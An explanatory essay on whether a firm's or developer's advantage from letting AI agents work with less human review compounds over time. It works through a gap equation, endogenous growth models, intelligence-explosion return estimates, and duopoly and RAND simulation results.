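# How Small Advantages from AI Autonomy Could Compound

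## What it means for a small advantage to compound

An advantage compounds when holding it makes the next one easier to get, as interest left in an account earns interest. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) now choose how much work AI systems may do without a person checking it, and one that allows more than its competitors may gain a small advantage in speed, cost or output. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) examines whether one firm's lead over a competitor tends to grow, because the leader works harder than the laggard, or to shrink.

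Suppose two software firms have the same AI models, the same budget and equally good engineers. At the cautious firm, an engineer reads and approves every change an AI system proposes. The permissive firm lets the system write, test and release routine changes overnight, and its engineers inspect a sample in the morning. If the permissive firm produces 10 percent more working software in the first year, its lead might stay at 10 percent, or the cautious firm might copy the practice and catch up. The lead would compound if the extra software brought in customers and money that put the permissive firm 25 percent ahead a year later and 50 percent ahead the year after.

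### Agents, autonomy and the premium

The AI system in the example is an agent, a term with no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents OpenAI's definition, in which an agent independently accomplishes tasks for a user, and one from Anthropic, in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the simplest definition and the easiest to use for measurement: an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

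*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats the level as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a mediocre one can run unattended on simple work. So the two firms can buy the same model and run it with different levels of autonomy.

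Real firms give AI different amounts of autonomy, though survey estimates of the differences vary. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports a poll of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. More than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The trade publication PYMNTS found that only 20 percent of large American companies would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions, since the larger figure covers chatbots, predictive models and older process automation as well as agents, and relies on managers' beliefs about what their teams are running.

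The permissions given to AI agents can also both expand and contract. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56 percent of organisations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone or were preparing to do so within a year. A month earlier the figure was 75 percent. Within Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, permissions have expanded with use. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent.

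The autonomy premium is the extra output, speed or cost saving that an actor gets by letting AI systems act with less human involvement than its rivals allow. The same agent therefore yields a different premium against different rivals. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that did not. Where an agent was the first AI tool in a project, monthly commits (recorded bundles of code changes) rose by 36 percent. Where developers already used AI coding assistants, commits rose by 3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The projects with assistants were also busier and more popular, which may have limited how fast they could take in agents' work. Still, a firm that allows more autonomy should be compared with a rival that already uses AI under supervision, and against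 that rival the premium looks small.

The size of the advantage from autonomy also depends on which output is measured. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of tools. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 percent, interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. Moving from interactive to autonomous agents therefore raised commits by about 17 percent (2.8 divided by 2.4). Software releases rose by only 30 percent across all three generations, and the separate estimates for autocomplete (10 percent) and interactive agents (20 percent) already account for that increase, so autonomy itself could have added almost nothing to releases. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, similarly found that only about 60 percent of the code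 agents produced survived into commits.

A lead, or gap, is the leader's advantage over a follower on a stated measure, usually expressed as a ratio or its logarithm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models two countries developing AI, distinguishes the capability gap from the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) and the catch-up time (how long the leader could stop and still stay ahead). In the paper's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops, because the follower has less and less to learn from the leader as the gap shrinks.

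Durable dominance is a lead that lasts or grows after the initial advantage has gone, and that rivals cannot undo with the means they have. A closely related concept is RAND's "decisive economic advantage", which *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes as a regime where feedback compounds an initial lead. Policy debate often assumes that a lead will become durable dominance, an assumption that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attacks. The United States has roughly ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, yet the paper argues that these advantages have not produced a lasting gap in capability.

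### The gap equation

Let G be the natural logarithm of the leader's output divided by the follower's. Two equal firms have G = 0, a leader with 10 percent more output has G = 0.095, and a leader with twice the output has G = 0.69. Over time the gap follows

dG/dt = s + kG

where s is the constant yearly edge, the amount by which the leader outgrows the follower each year when the two are level. The coefficient k is net feedback: reinforcement, by which a lead helps the leader to grow faster, minus diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge or technology to followers by publication, hiring, purchase or copying. A practice that pays off once adds to G and leaves s at zero, which makes it a level effect and not a growth-rate effect.

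In Gan's model, the leader advances at speed v, the follower advances at speed a through its own research, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G each month. The gap therefore changes at a rate of v − a − δG and settles at (v − a)/δ. This is the equation above with s = v − a and k = −δ, though Gan measures the gap as an absolute distance on a capability scale rather than as a logarithm.

If s = 0.10 and k = −0.3, the lead levels off at G = 0.10/0.3 = 0.33, where the yearly edge and the yearly erosion cancel. The leader then produces about 40 percent more than the follower, and the lead grows no further, however long the permissive firm keeps its edge. If the edge ends, for example because the cautious firm relaxes its own rules, G halves every 2.3 years (ln 2 divided by 0.3).

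If k = +0.3, any lead doubles in about 2.3 years when measured as a logarithm, even if s has fallen to zero. A 10 percent lead grows to 21 percent, then 46 percent, then 114 percent after about seven years. If the yearly edge also continues and the two firms start level, the leader's output as a multiple of the follower's is as follows:

| Net feedback (s = 0.10) | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
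|---|---|---|---|
| k = −0.3 | 1.09 | 1.30 | 1.37 |
| k = 0 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| k = +0.3 | 1.12 | 3.19 | about 580 |

A lead closes when k is negative and the edge has ended. It stays bounded when k is negative and the edge continues. It widens when k is positive or, more slowly, when k is zero and the edge continues. The 580 is not a forecast, because k will not stay constant over such a range. A leader that has won most of the customers has few left to win, and a follower that was slow to notice a new practice may copy it quickly once the gap starts to harm it. Either change can make a widening lead level off at a higher value.

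### Acceleration is not divergence

Both firms can speed up without either pulling away. Suppose that each firm's growth rate rises by r for every unit of its own log output, and that the follower also gains d for every unit of the gap, through diffusion. With L and F for the two log outputs and g for a growth rate common to both, the leader grows at g + s + rL and the follower at g + rF + dG. Subtract one from the other and g drops out:

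dG/dt = s + (r − d)G

So k = r − d. With r = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the lead settles at 40 percent even though both firms accelerate every year. The gap can also widen when the industry as a whole grows no faster than before. If customers leave the cautious firm for the permissive one, the permissive firm speeds up and the cautious firm slows down. An upward trend in AI progress across the industry is therefore weak evidence about k.

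### What raises k and what lowers it

A producer has increasing returns when doubling every input more than doubles output, so its unit costs fall as it grows. Learning-by-doing is improvement that comes from experience in producing or operating something, rather than from separate research. For example, the permissive firm's engineers find out sooner which kinds of change an agent gets wrong. A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does.

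A flywheel is a loop in which use of a product helps improve it, and the improvement attracts more use. In a data flywheel, developers improve the product using records of what users did, while in a revenue flywheel they spend the income on staff or computing hardware. In automated research, AI systems do part of the work of building better AI systems, so a better model helps the next one arrive sooner. The extreme form of automated research is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even when human labour, computing capacity and other outside inputs stop growing.

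A mechanism of this kind raises k only if the loop runs faster for the leading firm and that firm can keep the results. Suppose the permissive firm's overnight runs expose faults in a coding agent, and the vendor fixes them for every customer in the next version. This improvement adds to g, the growth that both firms share. Budd and colleagues found that competition tends to move toward whichever state gives the two firms the larger joint payoff, so k also depends partly on how much effort each firm chooses to make.

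Three forces work against a lead. The first is diminishing returns, where each further unit of input adds less than the one before. The leader has already made the easy improvements, so its next step takes more resources, which lowers r and can make it negative. The second is imitation, which raises d because a follower usually needs fewer resources to reach a result that someone else has shown to be possible. The third is a limit on how much extra output can be used. Output piles up at stages that have not sped up, such as code review, or goes unused because customers have no time to try new software.

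Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated work and the human effort that follows it, which means that neither substitutes well for the other. In their model, even unlimited automation of the earlier stage therefore yields only a finite gain. Such a bottleneck reduces s. It can also break the loop, because unreleased software brings in neither data nor revenue.

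### How each kind of evidence bears on the sign of k

Formal models can show which assumptions produce which sign, but not which assumptions hold. Gan estimated the diffusion rate by fitting the model to another group's judgements about lags and catch-up times, not by observing it, so the result changes with those judgements. In the simpler, constant-speed version, with catch-up time fixed at twelve months, a calendar lag of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, while a lag of eight months implies 58 percent.

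Historical records, by contrast, follow a lead from beginning to end, long enough to show whether k is positive or negative. *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. But these records don't show whether AI spreads between rivals at a similar rate to those technologies.

Records of deployed systems describe real use at scale, but most come from inside a single company. Anthropic, for example, can analyse only its own traffic, nearly half of it from software engineering, and cannot see whether a customer's staff later review an agent's work. Such data may show one company's gains leading to further gains, but tracking the gap between that company and a rival would require the same measurements over time from the rival.

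Experiments are the best way to isolate the effect of autonomy, because researchers can assign it at random while holding everything else fixed. But most are short and include no competitor who might copy the winner or lose customers to it. They help researchers estimate the size of a one-time gain or of s, but k can only be inferred.

Field studies of adopting organisations run for longer and can detect a fading premium. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, those that had already used AI assistants had 16 to 28 percent more commits in the first three months with agents and about 35 percent fewer by the sixth. A negative k could explain this pattern, but so could a backlog of complicated agent-written code, and the comparison projects were not competitors. The three cases in the table would also be hard to tell apart after one year, because they differ by only 0.03 in G and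 the standard error on the study's best-measured effect on commits is 0.05.

Surveys of companies are weaker evidence still. PYMNTS found that 24 percent of the heaviest AI users had annual revenue growth above 15 percent, compared with 12 percent of the lightest users, but describes this as a connection, not causation. Fast-growing companies may use more AI because they have more to spend on it. Even if AI did cause the growth, a single survey would measure the gap at only one date, and estimating k requires measurements at several.

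## Growth models: when a productivity edge raises growth and when it does not

Economists have a standard equation for technology that comes out of research. It shows when a productivity edge makes a firm grow faster for ever and when it only makes the firm larger. Let A be the stock of ideas a firm can use, R its research effort and θ the productivity of that effort. The ideas equation is

dA/dt = θ R A^(1 − b)

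New ideas depend on effort, R, and on the stock of ideas already found, A. The stock grows at the rate θR/A^b, where b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is zero, the size of the stock doesn't affect growth, but if b is positive, the same effort yields slower growth as the stock gets larger.

### What a 10 percent edge is worth

In Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), b = 0. A firm whose research becomes permanently 10 percent more productive therefore grows 10 percent faster, say at 2.2 percent a year instead of 2 percent. This is a growth-rate effect. The firm is about 10 percent ahead of where it would otherwise have been after 50 years and about 22 percent ahead after 100 years, and the gap keeps growing.

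In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), b is above zero, so growth can stay constant only if research effort keeps rising to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of research effort divided by b, and does not depend on θ. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) states the same result as the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. Returns increase because any number of people can use an idea at once.

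The 10 percent edge still raises the level of A. Growth returns to its old rate only when A^b is 10 percent higher than it would have been without the edge, so A ends up higher by a factor of 1.1^(1/b). This makes A 21 percent higher at b = 0.5, 10 percent higher at b = 1 and 5 percent higher at b = 2.

About half of this gain arrives by the time research effort has doubled. If effort grows by 3 percent a year, doubling takes 23 years, and growth stays above its long-run rate throughout. Jones argues that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years, partly because education levels rose. A few years of faster growth at a permissive firm would therefore be poor evidence that its long-run growth rate had risen.

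The gap equation gives the same answer for two firms when one has the 10 percent edge and neither learns from the other. If b = 0, net feedback k is zero and the lead widens steadily. If b is positive, k is negative and the lead levels off at G = 0.095/b.

The evidence favours a positive b. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed more and more research effort. Romer's case therefore seems to describe human research poorly, but this evidence leaves open what happens when the ideas themselves add to the research effort.

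### Putting AI into the research input

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the ideas equation to AI. In its version, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing capacity needed to train a model to a given level of ability. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

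Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on a product of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent while the number of human researchers and the stock of hardware stay the same. The developer can now train a better model, which raises AI capability by c percent. Each 1 percent increase in capability raises research effort by e percent, because AI does some of the research. Each 1 percent increase in effort raises the flow of new ideas by λ percent, where λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.

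AI therefore speeds up growth by λ × e × c percent, while the larger stock of ideas slows it by b percent. Growth accelerates if the gain is bigger than the loss, or

(λ/b) × e × c > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call λ/b the return to research. When the whole product is below one, progress slows unless staff and hardware keep growing.

### The calibration

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and research staff and the computing capacity used for experiments have each roughly tripled as well, so the return is about 1 (ln 3 divided by ln 3).

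Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Among past models, the ECI rose by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training capacity, or about 6.5 points with each unit increase in the natural logarithm of capacity. They treat capability as the exponential of the ECI and assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in computing capacity. Under these assumptions, c is about 6.5.

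The condition becomes 1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e must exceed 0.15, which means that one more ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that amount.

Past gains appear to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which puts the product of elasticities at roughly 0.6. Even this is probably too high, since labour is only one input to research and the authors think the engineers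 very likely overestimated the gain.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough because they have almost no direct evidence on e, and because developers do not publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. The return to research is also uncertain, because the threefold yearly figure covers only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. One estimate that includes later improvements is tenfold a year. If research effort were still tripling, a tenfold rate would raise the return to 2.1 and lower the bar to about 7 percent a point, which a true fourfold gain would clear. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the bar again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

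A separate way to estimate e gives a more pessimistic answer. Under the paper's assumptions, e equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a number for the value of better models relative to more copies of the same model. Older estimates of that number range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a developer would have to spend half its research budget on running AI for one ECI point to add 15 percent.

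The authors nevertheless think the loop is getting stronger, because each step in capability seems to help researchers more than the one before. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points hides such a trend. If the entire fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points brought a 19 percent gain, which is above the threshold.

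A feedback loop below the threshold can still increase the effect of a productivity edge. AI feedback acts like a lower b in the equation because it offsets part of the growing difficulty. With b = 1 and λ = 1, a 10 percent edge raises the long-run level by 10 percent without feedback. With a product of 0.6, the same edge raises it by 27 percent, and with a product of 0.9, by 159 percent. These are still level effects, but a developer could build a large lead long before AI progress became self-sustaining.

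### Could software progress accelerate alone?

If AI did all the research on AI software, doubling its efficiency would let the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. Then e × c equals 1, and acceleration depends only on whether the return to research exceeds 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. Doubling efficiency takes two papers at first, so one researcher needs two months, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes 75 percent as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take eight months.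 No real system could keep doubling forever, and Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to push the return below 1 eventually.

Eth and Davidson estimate the return by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research workforce grew. Their central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 because measures of training efficiency leave out gains in what models can do and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware for experiments, which a software-only loop would lack.

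The final range extends well below 1, so the estimates do not show whether the loop would sustain itself. Even if it did not, it could still produce a burst of progress. If the return were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold within a year before slowing down.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on later estimates of the return to research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the return stayed at the average of those values and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. But the 90 percent intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting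 authors on published papers, which can miss researchers in neighbouring fields whose work helped.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors, such as software and hardware, in which advances in one make research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

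For example, suppose that a 1 percent advance in software raises the flow of new software ideas by 0.7 percent and the flow of new hardware ideas by 0.4 percent, and that hardware advances have the same effects in reverse. Neither sector could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both advance by 1 percent, the flow of ideas in each rises by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years. Output becomes infinite because the simulation holds the strength of the loops constant, so the result is better evidence that weak loops can combine than that growth would follow this timeline.

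Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone sustains acceleration at about 50 percent, with about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are the authors' judgements, and the sources are not fully independent. Davidson co-wrote the network model as well as his report with Eth, and he is one of Chan's co-authors. Most of the models also build on Jones's approach, semi-endogenous growth. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as one of the two main approaches in current growth theory, and the one that community has almost always used to forecast AI's effects.

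### A developer's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to a small extra gain in one developer's research capability. Epidemiologists ask a similar question about an infection: does each case lead to more than one new case? Burtsev's reproduction number is

χa/σ

where a is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. Above one, the gain grows from one development cycle to the next. Below one, it fades.

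The speed of progress does not appear in this number. If ξ is the extra gain, v the current speed of progress and τ the time before a gain feeds into a new model, then

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

Speed multiplies both terms, so a developer that doubles its staff and hardware gets the benefits of a gain twice as fast but also reaches harder problems twice as fast. With σ = 1, χa = 0.8 and no delay, the extra gain fades at a rate of 0.2v, so faster progress only makes it fade sooner.

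Fast progress therefore does not prove self-amplification. Money, hardware and human effort can produce rapid improvement at a developer whose reproduction number is 0.8. A developer whose number has just passed 1 may show nothing unusual, because its gains grow very slowly at first. Burtsev concludes that a steep benchmark curve cannot show whether progress is self-amplifying. Researchers would have to measure, over several generations of models, how much each improvement helped to build the next and how much harder progress became.

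The small extra gain follows the same equation as a small lead over an identical developer that learns nothing from the leader. A reproduction number above one therefore means a positive k before diffusion. If more autonomy only makes a developer faster, it raises v but does not change the reproduction number. To raise the reproduction number, autonomy would have to increase a or χ, for example by reducing how much useful AI research is lost before it reaches the next model. Autonomy could also reduce χ because, as Burtsev notes, a highly autonomous system may produce a lot of work that fails evaluation.

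The time between models limits how fast even a self-amplifying developer can compound its gains. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between an improvement and its use in a new model, an extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much hardware the developer adds. The reproduction number will also fall below one as a given approach to AI runs out of improvements, unless a scientific advance opens up new ones. In Burtsev's version with several developers, shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single developer is.

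### Experiments, scale and narrow skills

AI researchers still need hardware for experiments, so a developer that adds a million of them without adding hardware may only lengthen the queue for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their estimates of how well labour can replace experimental capacity were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Chan and colleagues conclude from the paper that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help in that case, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

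Limited experimental capacity can matter even if labour can partly replace experiments. Suppose each input's elasticity equals its share of research costs, and labour's share is one third, roughly the share of AI model training costs that went to researchers' salaries in one study. If experimental capacity is fixed, 1 percent more AI labour then adds only a third of a percent to research effort. The return to research would have to exceed 3, far above Ho and Whitfill's central values.

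Eth and Davidson answer that efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. This is a good argument against a complete halt, but Eth and Davidson accept that relying on such workarounds may slow progress substantially. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises another objection to the standard explosion argument. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, so developers cannot always divide research among more workers.

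In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenge how algorithmic progress is measured. They estimate that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Many of the better algorithms therefore help mainly when a developer also has more hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for capability. The usual one is A × T, where T is training capacity. An extreme alternative is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 10, each formula gives 100. If AI research then raises A to 1,000, the usual formula gives 10,000 and the alternative still gives 100. If the alternative is right, past estimates of the return to research would be too high for a developer whose hardware had stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this.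 Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their hardware kept growing, and under a fixed limit they might look for algorithms that make better use of the hardware they have.

AI may also speed up some parts of research and leave others unchanged. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the compute for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

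They also separate the narrow capability that improves algorithms from the broad capability that produces economic output. The loop needs only the narrow kind. Optimising code gives quick, clear feedback, so AI could become very good at it while improving slowly at work that is harder to check or depends on scarce data. Skills could later spill over from one kind of work to the other. Until then, a developer that gave its agents more autonomy might pull far ahead in training efficiency while its customers noticed little difference in the product.

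## Models of two rivals: when a lead widens and when it closes

The ideas equation describes one developer at a time, so it leaves out how rivals compete for the same customers, copy each other and cut prices. Economists were modelling such contests long before AI agents existed.

### Lock-in and learning curves

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B, but all of them value the improvements that adoption brings. Once A is far enough ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so B gains no more customers. The paper calls this lock-in, and the technology that wins may not be the better one.

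Suppose lock-in happens when either technology gets ten adopters ahead, and until then each new buyer is equally likely to choose either one. If the two start level, lock-in takes 100 buyers on average. A technology that starts one adopter ahead wins 55 percent of the time, so a small early lead helps, but the outcome still depends mostly on chance. A technology that starts five ahead wins 75 percent of the time.

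Diminishing returns reverse the result. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a worked version of the mathematics, shows that a technology that gets too far ahead then loses its own supporters, so its lead shrinks instead of becoming permanent. In the long run, the starting position doesn't affect how often each technology leads.

Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, so nobody can cut prices to prevent lock-in. Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan added owners in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994). In their model, two firms sell to a series of buyers, and each sale lowers the seller's future costs. The leader's lower costs help it win the next sale, but the laggard may have more to gain from that sale because its costs are still falling steeply.

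Cabral and Riordan proved that the leader's chance of winning the next sale rises with its lead if the firms care either very little or very much about future profits. Between those extremes, they found examples in which the leader has no such advantage. Even where a lead does make the next sale more likely, the firms cut prices so far to gain experience that both would earn more if learning were impossible.

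Costs in this model stop falling after enough sales, so a follower that stays in business eventually catches up. In *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (2010), David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues changed the model so that firms can also lose know-how, as they do when experienced staff leave. If this forgetting is weak, leads appear but don't last. If it is very strong, neither firm invests in experience, so no lead appears. If it is moderate, one firm can dominate indefinitely, because the leader sells enough to replace the know-how it loses, while the follower loses know-how as fast as it gains it.

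Forgetting reduces a leader's advantage, as diffusion does, but both firms forget, and the firm with fewer sales finds it harder to rebuild its knowledge.

### The RAND model

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, applied similar feedback to AI in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which models two economies, a leader and a follower. Sytsma calls a compounding lead decisive when no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in the time that matters.

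The model tracks three gaps, each the logarithm of a ratio: technology (x), deployment (z) and hardware (h). Deployment means how widely an economy puts AI to productive use. After any head start has ended, and while hardware is plentiful,

dx/dt = βz − ux

dz/dt = ρx − wz

Here β (learning) is the rate at which wider deployment improves the leader's technology, and ρ (deployment response) is the rate at which better technology widens deployment. The technology gap decays at rate u as knowledge spreads. The deployment gap decays at rate w as the leader's market fills up and the follower adopts AI too.

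A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/w, and a deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of β/u. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies a lead by βρ/(uw), and the lead widens if

βρ > uw

The loop changes when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. Only AI that actually runs can generate learning, so h replaces z in the technology equation. Better technology now raises deployment by a longer route: it increases income, and the leader spends part of that income on hardware. If investment capital moves quickly, the income gap is x + h, and

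dh/dt = μ(x + h) − qh

where μ is reinvestment and q is the decay rate of the hardware gap. Extra hardware earns income that pays for more hardware, so the net decay rate is q − μ. The lead now widens if

βμ > u(q − μ)

Neither threshold depends on the size or length of the head start. A leader that requires fewer human checks, and so deploys more AI, may only start with a larger z. Requiring fewer checks could turn a shrinking lead into a growing one only if it also raised β, ρ or μ, or lowered one of the decay rates.

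### Two parameter sets, two hardware conditions

Sytsma illustrates different futures with several sets of parameter values. One is a "stable gap", in which the lead persists but stays bounded. Another is a "development flywheel", in which deployment and learning keep widening the lead even though the technology spreads quickly. Readers can check both against the two thresholds. The last two rows give the growth rate that the logarithmic gap eventually approaches.

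| | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rates u, w and q | 0.15 each | 0.20 each |
| Learning β | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Deployment response ρ | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reinvestment μ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Plentiful hardware: βρ against uw | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.81 > 0.04 |
| Scarce hardware: βμ against u(q − μ) | 0.010 < 0.015 | 0.09 > 0.02 |
| Yearly growth, plentiful hardware | +13% | +70% |
| Yearly growth, scarce hardware | −2% | +15% |

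The seemingly stable gap would widen if hardware were plentiful, with the lead doubling about every five years. It stays bounded because hardware runs short. On the widening path, the hardware gap would be only about 30 percent of the deployment gap, so the leader would soon want more AI than it could run. The lead then shrinks with a half-life of about 32 years, which is slow enough that the gap looks roughly stable in a 20-year simulation.

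The development flywheel passes both thresholds, though scarce hardware lengthens its doubling time from one year to four and a half. Sytsma designed this example to show that a decisive advantage doesn't require AI that improves itself. It shows this only with learning and deployment response both set to 0.9. Sytsma considers values from 0 to 1 for each and says neither has an empirical precedent.

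Reinvestment matters just as much when hardware is scarce. Sytsma varies it from 0.003, based on current cloud spending, to 0.1, which represents wartime mobilisation. At 0.003, even with the strongest learning and the slowest hardware decay in the model, the lead widens only if the technology gap decays by less than about 3 percent a year.

### What the simulations can show

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Half the runs let capital adjust quickly to differences in productivity, and half made it adjust slowly. With quick adjustment, the outcomes after 20 years were:

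| Head start | Lead closes | Lead widens, below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start hardly changes the share of leads that close, because neither threshold depends on the head start. It does make more of the widening leads extreme, because the feedback has a larger gap to multiply. Slow capital delays extreme gaps but rarely prevents a lead from widening. With a three-month head start, slow capital lowers the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 39 percent.

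Some of these head starts are large. At the top of the sampled range, technology and deployment each grow about 2.7-fold a year. Two years at that rate would produce a 55-fold income gap even without feedback, if hardware kept up. But a widening lead can remain modest. In the runs where the lead widened without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent above the follower's after 20 years. Under Sytsma's test, these leads qualify as decisive advantages, although a follower facing a gap of that size would presumably still have ways to respond.

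Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had self-reinforcing technology, in which the technology gap increased its own growth instead of decaying. In almost all of the other 82, the leader widened its lead by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two relied on deployment and learning alone, because hardware usually limited how far deployment could grow.

The 96 percent depends heavily on how Sytsma chose the parameters. The simulation draws the technology coefficient evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, where negative values mean decay and positive values mean self-reinforcement, so about 62 percent of draws are positive. Every positive draw makes the lead widen, whatever the other parameters are and whether or not hardware is scarce.

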